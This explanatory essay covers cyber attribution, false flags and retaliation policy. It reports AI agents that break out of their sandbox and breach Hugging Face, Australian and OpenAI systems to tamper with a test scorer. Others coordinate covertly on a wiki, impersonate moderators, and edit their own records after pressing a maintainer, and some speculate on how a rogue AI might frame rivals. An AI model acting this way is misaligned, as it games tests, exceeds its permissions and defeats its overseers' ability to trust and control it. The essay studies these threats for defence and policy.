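Investigators can sometimes get new evidence by publishing what they have found. When Kaspersky exposed a spying operation called Careto in 2014, its operators dismantled it within an hour. After another firm, Mandiant, published a report on a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days. A reaction like this shows that someone controlled the servers and how quickly they could act. The report doesn't have to accuse anyone. Kaspersky named no suspect in its reports on two other operations, and both disappeared anyway. A government that suspects a false flag could likewise publish the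 technical details without naming the rival.

### What happens if nobody considers an impostor

Simple arithmetic shows why investigators should always list an impostor among the suspects. Suppose Belmar's investigators are considering three explanations for the break-in at Dunmore. Before examining the code, they put the probability that Arden did it at 60%, that an impostor framed Arden at 10%, and that someone else did it without trying to frame anybody at 30%.

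They then find markings of the kind Corvo's programmers leave. Arden would leave such markings about half the time, since it might remove them first. An impostor would leave them 90% of the time, because it wants them to be found. Anyone else would leave something similar by coincidence 5% of the time. All these figures are invented.

To update their estimates, the investigators multiply each starting probability by the chance of seeing the markings if that explanation were true. This gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for Arden, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for an impostor, and 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for someone else. They then divide each result by the total, 0.405. The same steps apply to the next piece of evidence.

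| Explanation | At the start | Chance of the markings | After the markings | Chance of hard-to-forge evidence | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 60% | 50% | 74% | 40% | 98% |
| An impostor | 10% | 90% | 22% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Someone else | 30% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |

The markings raise the probability that Arden did it to 74%, but they also more than double the probability that an impostor did. If the investigators hadn't considered an impostor, they would have divided 0.30 by 0.315 and got 95% for Arden, which American intelligence analysts would report as "almost certainly" instead of "likely".

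Investigators who leave out the possibility of an impostor go further wrong as they find more evidence that is easy to fake. Suppose they find a second clue, such as file names in Arden's language, with the same probabilities as the markings and independent of them. The probability that Arden was responsible should now fall to 65%, and the probability of an impostor should rise to 35%, because an impostor would reliably plant both clues, whereas a real attacker would probably have cleaned up at least one. Investigators who left out the impostor would see the second clue as confirmation and become 99.5% confident that it was Arden. Real clues are seldom independent, because a careless attacker tends to leave several, so the drop would usually be smaller. Investigators should still be uneasy when every clue that is easy to fake points to the same culprit.

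The hard-to-forge evidence in the table might be a report from an informant in Arden's defence ministry, written before the break-in. Investigators would have only a 40% chance of finding such a report if Arden is guilty, but they would be very unlikely to find one if it isn't. Finding one raises the probability that Arden is guilty to 98%. If they look for such evidence and find none, that probability falls to 64%, and the probability that an impostor did it rises to 31%.

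The result also depends on the starting figures. If Belmar had known about the theft at Corvo, it might have started with 40% for Arden, 30% for an impostor and 30% for someone else. The same markings would then have made an impostor the leading suspect, at 56% against Arden's 41%. Officials should ask for the calculation with several sets of starting figures, and be wary if the answer depends on which set they use. The calculation alone can't settle whether to retaliate, because that also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

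### What AI changes

AI makes it easier to imitate another attacker. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the public profiles of five hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea, then had them attack simulated networks defended by other AI agents. When the attackers got deep into a network, most of the techniques they used were in the profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers, most of whom work for a firm that develops AI security tools, conclude that anyone with access to a suitable model can now carry out a false-flag attack.

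That goes beyond what the experiment showed. The researchers used the same public profiles to instruct the agents and to score them, and they didn't ask any human analysts to guess who was behind the attacks. Hacking groups also share many techniques, so an attack that matches one group's profile may match another's about as well. And the agents used no custom malware and made little effort to hide their tracks, whereas some of the real groups hide theirs well.

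Whichever group they were imitating, the agents began with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing. Most of those that broke in also took over the defenders' own monitoring software, which no profile had told them to do. If several states' hackers come to rely on the same few models, their attacks may look alike, and a rogue AI's attack may look like any of theirs without any effort at disguise. Agents that were stopped early left only these generic traces, so good defences may leave investigators with less evidence for identifying the attacker.

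Signs that an AI carried out an attack don't rule out many suspects either. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thinks it is safe to assume that every attacker now uses AI for something, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

A case that Google reported in November 2026 shows how little evidence there may be of who is behind an attack. Without human involvement, a system that Google calls exploit_agent compares web software before and after a security patch, works out which flaw the patch fixed, writes an attack on that flaw and runs it. Its targets were mostly French websites. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers because of Russian comments in the code, and that it did not name a group or a state. Google was right not to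 go further, because comments are about the easiest clue to fake, although nothing public suggests that anyone faked these.

The attackers left plenty of other traces. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the system was found on an exposed server alongside stolen data and a script for removing other hackers' back doors. Agents with no restrictions make a lot of noise, which for now makes them easier to detect and may also help investigators identify who is behind them. Rid and Buchanan point out that one mistake can give an intruder away. An agent that takes thousands of actions has many chances to make one. A rogue AI trying to frame somebody would presumably be more careful, and it could also produce many false traces for investigators to sort through.

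Some of the best evidence about an AI agent is out of the attacker's reach. Many agents run on a model that a company hosts, and the company can log every request under a customer's account. To link an attack to an account, those logs have to be matched with what the victim saw. In the Hugging Face breach, nobody could name the source until the two sides had connected their investigations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quicker way. An authority such as the police plants distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asks the company to search a short period of its logs for that content. If the attacker might filter out odd phrases, the authority can use content that the agent needs for its task.

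A match would be strong evidence, because a forger who can write comments in any language would still have trouble altering a model company's logs. But the method assumes that the company is honest, which a government may doubt if the company is in the rival's country. A match also identifies only an account, which a thief may have been using. The method doesn't work on models that attackers run on their own machines. Exploit_agent used both company-hosted and self-run models, and a rogue AI would have good reason to run its own copy.

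AI can also speed up the forensic work. *LCC-LLM* (2026) describes a collection of about 34,000 program files that its developers took apart to help language models attribute malware. The developers warn that existing models can produce unsupported clues and invent claims about threats. Balassone and colleagues cite a finding by Mezzi and others that language models were inconsistent and overconfident when they attributed attacks. If a model invented a link to a rival, it would mislead defenders just as forged evidence would.

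Researchers have also begun testing whether AI tools can spot false flags. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes a test in which a model decides whether a clue, such as text that mimics another attacker's tools, was planted to mislead. The model answers yes or no, but an official needs a probability and the reasons for it. Letting an AI judge the evidence is also risky because the attacker wrote much of it. A rogue AI could tailor its traces to the investigating model, or even include instructions for it. It is probably safest to have AI sort the logs and suggest explanations, and to have people check any finding that names a rival.

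Incident counts don't measure how common framing is. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or may have done so. Of these, 177 date from 2026, up to 17 November, and 80 from all of 2025. The database classes 25 of the 289 as attacks that AI ran on its own. Its compilers stress that they count published reports. Victims keep some attacks quiet and never notice others, and part of the rise may come from greater interest in the subject. An official therefore can't use these figures to decide whether to start with a 10% or a 1% probability that an impostor staged the evidence.

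Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. For most of the others, the public relies on one organisation's reading of the evidence. Olympic Destroyer might still be attributed to North Korea if only one firm had examined it. Before a government accuses a rival based on a single firm's or agency's findings, it should give the raw evidence to another team without telling them whom the first one suspects.

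## Telling a rival's order from a rival's runaway system

Even if the evidence passes every check for staging and the attack did come from the rival's computers, the victim still doesn't know whether anyone on the other side intended it. Until recently, this doubt arose mostly because hackers can launch attacks from other people's machines. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems without OpenAI's knowledge, so officials now also have to consider that a rival's own AI system may have attacked without the rival knowing.

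### Four explanations for the same trail

In the invented case, someone attacked Dunmore's data centre in Belmar from servers in Arden. If Belmar's investigators trace the attack to those servers and stop there, four explanations remain. Arden's government may have ordered the attack. Arden's defender AI may have overreached, perhaps by chasing an intruder across the border. Another AI system in Arden, such as one a firm was testing, may have acted outside its owner's orders. Or an outsider may have used the servers without Arden's knowledge, which is what happened.

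| Explanation | Evidence for it | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The rival ordered it | Orders or preparations from before the attack; targets that serve the rival's policy; later use of whatever the attackers took | Treat it as the rival's act, with protests, sanctions or proportionate retaliation |
| The rival's defender AI overreached | A threat that the AI was following when it crossed the border; little interest in anything else on the network | Demand that the rival halt the AI, narrow its permissions and pay for the damage; check whether someone baited it |
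| A runaway system did it | Records of an unrelated task; targets of little use to the rival; damage to the owner's own systems | Give the owner the technical details, and ask it to stop the system and keep the records |
| An outsider used the rival's machines | An earlier break-in on those machines; connections into them from somewhere else | Warn the rival, compare evidence with it, and go after the outsider |

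The table is an inference from the 2026 incidents and from older cases of human hacking, such as Turla's use of Iranian servers. Its rows overlap. A defender AI that crosses a border without orders is also a runaway system, but it has its own row because the rival's government chose to give it powers against intruders and can take them away. If the government secretly ordered it to cross, the case belongs in the first row.

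An order and a runaway system are probably the hardest to tell apart, because a government that ordered an attack has a reason to blame a malfunction. The most useful evidence is therefore evidence the government would struggle to fabricate afterwards. In the meantime, the victim can block the attack, save its logs and tell the owner of the machines what it saw, since these steps make sense under all four explanations.

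### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an owner who didn't know what its AI was doing. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents taking the test were not supposed to have internet access.

Other OpenAI agents had already been active on Hugging Face in May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 13 May an agent looking for a missing file used a Hugging Face user's access token that was already exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that researchers who reviewed the activity said the agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site itself for weaknesses. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the activity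 on 26 May was connected to the July breach.

Some people at OpenAI saw warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to ExploitGym, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI closed the route it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

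The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and used an AI model to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Several days later it still had not publicly attributed the attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*.

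OpenAI read the disclosure and, as a worried customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this query to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. The later technical report dates it to 17 July.

On 19 July OpenAI received another alert about odd activity in its research systems, but nobody yet saw a link to Hugging Face. The next day, responders searched files that the agents had stored in an outside account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two because its investigators had found that the attacker had taken them. Those investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI now had good reason to think that its own agents were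 the attacker, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

So for a week after the attack ended, neither the victim nor the owner knew who was responsible, and each had only part of the evidence. A few matching details were enough to connect the two investigations without either company opening its networks to the other. But they found the match almost by accident, when one company asked the other for a favour.

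The same events might have gone much worse between hostile states. Suppose a ministry finds the name of a rival's laboratory in its logs, and the laboratory then writes to ask whether its own data is safe. The ministry could easily take the question as mockery, or as an attempt to find out how much the ministry knows. If the laboratory later explained, truthfully, that some test agents had escaped while looking for answers, the explanation would sound like a poor excuse.

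### What the OpenAI agents were after

When the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, they were cheating on a test that OpenAI had given them. Nobody had told them to attack, and nothing suggests that they were trying to frame a rival or start a quarrel.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Most agents there already had the right answer, but they had read the test's published code and believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not. Redwood Research's independent investigation found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

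Investigators could establish this because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. Another paused, and a different agent told it to go ahead, setting a six-minute deadline. An investigator looking for an order would have found one, but it came from another agent.

The agents also attacked their owner, OpenAI. Between 9 and 19 July they broke into its research systems and gained administrator control of a computing cluster. This is good evidence that no one ordered the attacks, because a government or firm that wanted to attack someone abroad would have little reason to let its agents break into its own systems. An owner who admits to such damage also admits to poor security, which makes the admission more believable.

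A hostile government might still refuse to believe any of this, because the reasoning records belonged to the suspect and the agents had controlled some of the suspect's machines. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour, and the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. A rival state would presumably want reviewers it had helped choose, and this kind of review would be much harder to arrange for a secret military system.

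An official can also infer something about an owner's intent from how quickly it stops a runaway system, but should allow for honest delay. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it shut down one more version it had missed. If a rival's system is still active two days after the rival promised to stop it, the rival may simply not have found every copy.

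### Incidents that outside researchers found

In another case, the owner did know about its agents' activity and said nothing. In May and June 2026, these agents used a small German programmers' wiki to swap answers to test questions. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts and concludes that these agents were probably separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. The agents on the wiki identified themselves as OpenAI's, and some also impersonated the site's moderators.

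ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other customers. An investigator with only the network addresses could have traced the edits only as far as Microsoft's data centres.

OpenAI reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks before outsiders published their findings in September. Reuters, in a passage that Willison quotes, reported that some staff, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen the internal investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. A foreign government can't tell whether an owner who conceals an incident is hiding an embarrassing accident or an order. An owner who wants the world to believe an incident was an accident should report it before anyone else finds it.

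Outsiders have become fairly good at finding these agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and phrases that the wiki agents reused. Within hours he was sharing sites that the original report had not mentioned. Swarmchasers, a group he belongs to, has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. But names and phrases are among the easiest kinds of evidence to fake, and these are now public, so a rogue AI could adopt them and pass for one of OpenAI's agents.

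*Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Transluce, an AI safety non-profit, examined three more break-in campaigns and attributed two of them to OpenAI's agents. One targeted Data USA, a site that presents American government statistics, and the other targeted an Australian government website. The third, against a digital library at the University of New Mexico, looked similar in some ways, but its source remained unclear. Leaving it unattributed seems right, since several firms run similar tests and their agents may well get stuck and misbehave in similar ways.

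The Australian case is the most useful for an official because the victim was a government. In an internal test, OpenAI asked agents questions about Australia. When the agents couldn't find the answers in public sources, they looked for private data and got into a website of the country's health statistics agency. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said they took non-public statistics but did not reach any patient data. OpenAI said the activity involved "several Australian government websites".

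The breach became public in September, when Transluce published its findings. Australia and the United States are close allies, which must have made it easier to accept that no one had ordered the break-in. Had they been rivals, the choice of target would not have cleared the AI's owner, because a foreign intelligence service might want unpublished health statistics. The test questions would have been better evidence, particularly if OpenAI could show that it wrote them before the breach.

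### The agents linked to Tencent

A similar case involving two large, competing Chinese firms became known in October 2026. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes a large group of AI agents that tried to get information out of Amap, Alibaba's equivalent of Google Maps, between 28 September and 8 October. The researchers, from Swarmchasers, found that the agents' code ran on Tencent's cloud platform, in an environment that matched the infrastructure of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI unit. Dates in the agents' work suggested an East Asian time zone.

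Some of the agents called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, though the researchers think the agents were likely mistaken. Anyone who believed them would have concluded that an American firm's AI was behind an operation against a Chinese map service, much like a false flag that nobody had planned.

Two days after the researchers published, Tencent confirmed that agents it used to evaluate other developers' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. It said the activity did not come from its Hunyuan models and that it had found no deliberate targeting, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). The admission and the denial can both be true because up to three parties can be behind an AI agent: the developer of the model, the operator who gives it tasks, and the company that owns the computers. To find out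 who could have stopped an agent, investigators mostly need to identify the operator, which here was Tencent even if another firm had built the model.

The agents' questions are evidence against the idea that Tencent was spying on a competitor, though an official in Alibaba's position might still suspect it. The agents asked, for example, which entrances visitors commonly use at parks, museums and zoos. A firm seeking its rival's map data would presumably have wanted something more valuable. Most of the 2,818 recorded attempts failed, but some returned information, including visitor figures for Chengdu Zoo. Tencent's explanation is plausible, but the finding that there was no deliberate targeting rests on its own review.

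Agents on assigned tasks can still lie about who they are. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, Scientific American reports. The agent wasn't trying to blame a rival, but the test suggests that owners should store an agent's records where the agent can't change them. Otherwise, a rival will have a good reason to dismiss those records.

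### How China's security ministry described the wiki agents

Governments have begun to comment on each other's runaway systems. On 17 September 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service as well as a security agency, published an article about the German wiki. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports that the ministry described OpenAI agents that "hijacked" the site while carrying out test tasks, taught each other how to get around restrictions, and moved to backup pages when the administrators deleted their posts. The ministry criticised the companies involved for not promptly disclosing the details, though they had found the abnormal activity within weeks.

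The ministry presented the episode as a failure of control and did not allege that the American government had ordered any of it. It advised that when an agent does something unauthorised, the people in charge should stop it at once and preserve the records. American officials could hold China to the same advice if a Chinese system got out of control.

The article is weak evidence of goodwill. The victim was a German hobby site, so China lost nothing by accepting that it was an accident, and the story embarrassed an American firm anyway. If the agents had spent June inside a Chinese ministry, the response might have been very different. According to the article, the agents also confirmed each other's identities using labels they gave themselves, such as "OpenAI researcher". A rogue AI that wanted Chinese officials to blame OpenAI would now know which labels those officials recognise.

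### When an act counts as the state's own

International law has its own test for deciding whose act something was. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set it out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as existing law. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act that is legally its own and breaches one of its international obligations.

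An act counts as a state's own if one of its organs, such as its army or an intelligence agency, did it, even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions. The same goes for a private body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The acts of other private people or groups count only if they were acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later acknowledges and adopts the act as its own.

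The articles don't mention AI. The natural reading is that an AI system is a tool whose acts are attributed to whoever runs it. On that reading, Arden is responsible if its army's defender AI overreaches, even if nobody ordered the intrusion. Arden might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to obey the law. But that plea fails if a state has assumed the risk, and after the incidents of 2026 it would be hard to call a runaway agent unforeseen.

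The law treats an ordered attack and a defender AI's overreach in much the same way. The victim can claim compensation for either, but it shouldn't respond to overreach as if it were deliberate. A rival that lost control of its defender AI needs to fix it, and threats may make the rival less willing to admit the failure.

On the public facts, the Australian break-in was not an act of the United States. The runaway system belonged to OpenAI, which is a private firm rather than an organ of the United States, and nobody in the American government appears to have told the firm's agents to enter an Australian website. The International Court of Justice set a high bar for state control in 1986, in a case about the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The court held that this support did not make the rebels' abuses American acts, because the United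 States had not had effective control of the operations in which they happened. A government that merely buys a firm's models has far less control over the firm's tests than the United States had over the Contras.

Responsibility for an intrusion by Corvo, the firm in Arden, would be harder to assign. If a law gave Corvo the power to disable hostile servers on the government's behalf, Arden would be responsible for Corvo's defender AI even when the AI went too far. If Corvo only had a contract to carry out the government's instructions, lawyers would argue over whether the intrusion was part of the job or clearly went beyond it. If the runaway system was an unrelated product that Corvo was testing, the intrusion would probably not count as Arden's act.

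A government can also make a private act its own afterwards. The International Court of Justice did not treat the militants' initial attack on the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 as Iran's act. But Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the court held that this made it an act of the state. If a runaway system from one of its firms steals a rival's files, a government should therefore return or seal them, and certainly shouldn't announce that it is keeping them.

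### The disputed duty of due diligence

Even if a runaway system's act is not the state's own, the state may have broken a duty of its own by letting it happen. In the classic case, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. Lawyers call the effort this requires "due diligence."

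Governments disagree about whether the duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. A United Nations group of government experts wrote in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but it presented this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany and the Netherlands, among others, regard due diligence as a legal obligation that applies to cyber operations. Britain and Israel have said that no such binding rule has yet emerged for cyberspace. Supporters argue that the general duty covers every kind of activity on a state's territory, including cyber operations. Sceptics reply that a custom becomes binding only when states follow it because they believe the law requires it, and that calling the norm voluntary suggests they don't believe this. They also worry that a binding duty would make governments feel obliged to monitor all the traffic that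 crosses their territory.

Even where the duty applies, it may not help much with runaway systems, because it depends on what the state knew. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI recognised its part in it, so American officials could hardly have known the source in time to stop it. Albania closely watched the channel where the mines lay, but few governments monitor private laboratories' tests. Some lawyers would also hold a state responsible for what it should have known. That standard may become harder to meet as such incidents become common, but it is hard to say which tests a government should have inspected.

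If the victim, Belmar, sends Arden's government a list of the attacking servers and the times of the attacks, Arden can no longer say it didn't know. If Arden then refuses to investigate, Belmar has a much stronger legal case and somewhat stronger grounds for suspecting that Arden ordered the attacks. If Arden quickly stops the activity and hands over records, an accident becomes more likely, although a guilty government could do the same.

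A state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop a breach, only against a state responsible for the breach. A state that misjudges who is responsible acts at its own risk and may owe compensation. If a private firm's runaway system is to blame and the firm's government has broken no duty, the victim may still plead necessity for disabling a machine abroad. That plea requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way to protect it, so the theft of a few statistics would fall far short.

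The victim can also bring a legal claim against the firm. Mallesons, a law firm, advises that organisations in Australia will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do, under laws such as those on privacy and negligence. A claim against a foreign firm may be slow and hard to enforce, but it lets the victim blame the firm without accusing its government of an attack.

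## Setting limits on retaliation, above all automated retaliation

A defender AI with permission to retaliate can do so within seconds, while investigators need days, and often months, to work out who carried out an attack and whether anyone ordered it. In the invented case, Belmar's system had disabled the servers in Arden before any person looked at the evidence. A government therefore has to decide in advance what its defender AI may do without human approval, and how sure people must be before they approve anything more.

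### How a false signal grows

Suppose a rogue AI stages an attack of size 1 on Belmar and makes it look like Arden's work. Size could be measured in servers affected or hours of service lost. Belmar's defender AI retaliates against Arden with *g* times what it received, Arden's responds with *g* times that, and so on. The tenth response has size *g*¹⁰. If *g* is 1.3, this is about 13.8. If *g* is 0.8, it is about 0.11, and the retaliation dies out.

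The two sides may have different gains, with one answering more heavily than the other. The violence then grows if the product of the two gains exceeds 1. If Arden answers with 1.5 times what it receives and Belmar with 0.6 times, each full round multiplies the violence by 0.9, so it shrinks. If Belmar moves up to 0.8, each round multiplies it by 1.2, so it grows. Either side can therefore end the loop alone by lowering its own gain enough. Against a rival that always doubles, answering with less than half of what it receives is enough. However, the restrained side will take more damage than it inflicts, and its public may not like that.

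Misreading can push the product above 1 without anyone intending it. Belmar, for example, thought it was disabling a few hostile servers, while Arden saw an attack on hospitals. Suppose both sides mean to answer with 0.9 times what they received, but each overestimates the damage by 20%. Each response is then 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, times the size of the one before, and the tenth is more than twice the size of the original attack, even though both governments believe they have held back.

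The speed of retaliation determines how many exchanges happen before people notice. Ten exchanges take less than two minutes at ten seconds each. If each one has to wait an hour for approval, they take ten hours, and by then somebody will probably have phoned the other side. But fast retaliation is dangerous when information arrives slowly. If Belmar orders its system to stop and Arden's logs are running five minutes behind, Arden's system will keep retaliating against attacks that have already ended.

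A gain below 1 also protects better against a single incident than against repeated ones. If *g* is 0.8 and the rogue AI adds a new incident of size 1 at every exchange, hostility levels off at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 instead of dying out.

This is a toy model, and real governments don't retaliate by a fixed multiple. In past cyber conflicts, rivals mostly responded at a similar or lower level, which suggests that people usually keep the gain at or below 1. There seem to be no comparable data on defender AIs.

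### The flash crash and the "flash war"

The best-known case of automated systems triggering each other comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell to about 9% below its opening level. Much of the drop took only minutes, and the index recovered most of the loss almost as fast. American regulators traced the worst of it to a fund company's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate based on the market's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and began trading them among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

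The Chicago exchange's computers then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb.

Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, admitted to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and American authorities say he did so on the day of the crash. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to it, but he is a real example of an outsider feeding false signals to automated systems that were already reacting to each other.

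Paul Scharre, a former American soldier and Pentagon official, argues in *Army of None* (2018) that autonomous weapons could produce a "flash war". Systems on two sides would react to each other faster than their commanders could follow, and the fighting could escalate before anyone decided that it should. Scharre points out that a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel absurd trades, but no outside authority can pause a war.

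The comparison with trading programs only works if states let their systems retaliate automatically. Trading programs are built to trade with each other, but most of the defender AIs that governments have described in public would block attacks or patch flaws in their own networks. Two systems that only do this can't start a flash war, though they can cause each other minor problems.

Some governments seem to want systems that retaliate automatically. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would block cyber attacks automatically and could also fire back. Snowden objected that attackers can route their traffic through an innocent country, so the United States might strike a hospital there. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global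 Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect states to be tempted by a "cyber dead hand", an automated system that would retaliate if an enemy killed a country's leaders or cut it off from cyberspace. They think it would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber weapon of the kind they describe.

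A cyber dead hand, which retaliates automatically when it loses contact with its human operators, would be one of the most dangerous systems a state could build if a rogue AI were at large. The rogue AI could trigger it just by cutting the country's connections, without forging a convincing attack or fooling investigators. A few accidentally damaged cables might also trigger it. A defender AI that loses contact with its operators should fall back to protecting its own network.

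### How sure to be before retaliating

A government can work out how strong the evidence has to be by comparing the costs of two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is guilty, *W* the cost of striking an innocent rival, including whatever it does in return, and *D* the cost of waiting when the rival is guilty. Striking now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pD*. Striking is better only if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to

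*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If *W* is 9 and *D* is 1, the bar is 0.9. If Belmar's investigators had remembered to consider impostors, they would have put the probability that Arden did it at 0.74, which is below the bar. If they had forgotten, they would have put it at 0.95, and that one omission would have been enough to cause a wrongful attack.

Even the 0.95 may overstate the case for retaliation, because it is only the probability that the attack came from Arden. If *W* is the harm from striking a rival that gave no order, then *p* has to be the probability that the rival did give one. Suppose Belmar is 95% sure that the attack came from Arden, and thinks it 80% likely that, if so, someone in authority ordered it. Then *p* is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, which is too low to justify retaliation.

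The bar depends on the response as well as on the evidence. These figures are invented, like the ones above:

| Response | *W* | *D* | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the rival's traffic for an hour | 0.2 | 1 | 17% |
| Disable servers abroad in a way that can be undone | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Destroy servers abroad | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Destroy servers abroad during a military crisis | 49 | 1 | 98% |

Officials are likely to get *D* wrong, because it's easy to confuse the loss from waiting with the loss from never responding. If Belmar can retaliate just as well next week, it loses very little by waiting, and the bar is close to 100%. Punishment can nearly always wait, because taking a week to respond probably won't hurt a government's reputation for answering attacks, though taking a year may. A government has a good reason to hurry only when an attack is still doing damage, and then the purpose of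 responding is to stop the attack.

A rogue AI that understood this would try to make waiting look dangerous. It might plant malware with a timer that runs out at dawn, or leak a plan for a second, larger attack. Officials should be suspicious of evidence that pressures them to act quickly.

### Crises played by language models

Researchers have tested how AI systems handle crises by having language models play national leaders. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran one of the early experiments in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, copies of the same model played eight invented nations and chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran ten 14-turn games for each combination of five models and three opening scenarios. They scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60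 for a nuclear strike.

None of the models de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the games. In the neutral scenario, where nobody had attacked anyone, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict the jumps.

One scenario opened with a cyber attack by one nation on another, which makes it the most relevant to a staged incident. The attack made surprisingly little difference. Of the four models with safety training, two escalated slightly more than in the neutral scenario and two slightly less. These models tended to escalate with or without the attack. All of them are now obsolete, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

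Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they planned to do, truthfully or not, and then moved at the same time.

The game also included accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with something more severe. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. At 10% per action, a player who takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. In the tournament, 86% of games had one. Some players tried to take advantage of their own accidents. A Claude player reasoned that an accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". The accidents are the closest thing in these experiments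 to a staged attack, because one side has to respond to an act that the other side's leader never chose.

Threats mostly failed, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose any of the eight available kinds of concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

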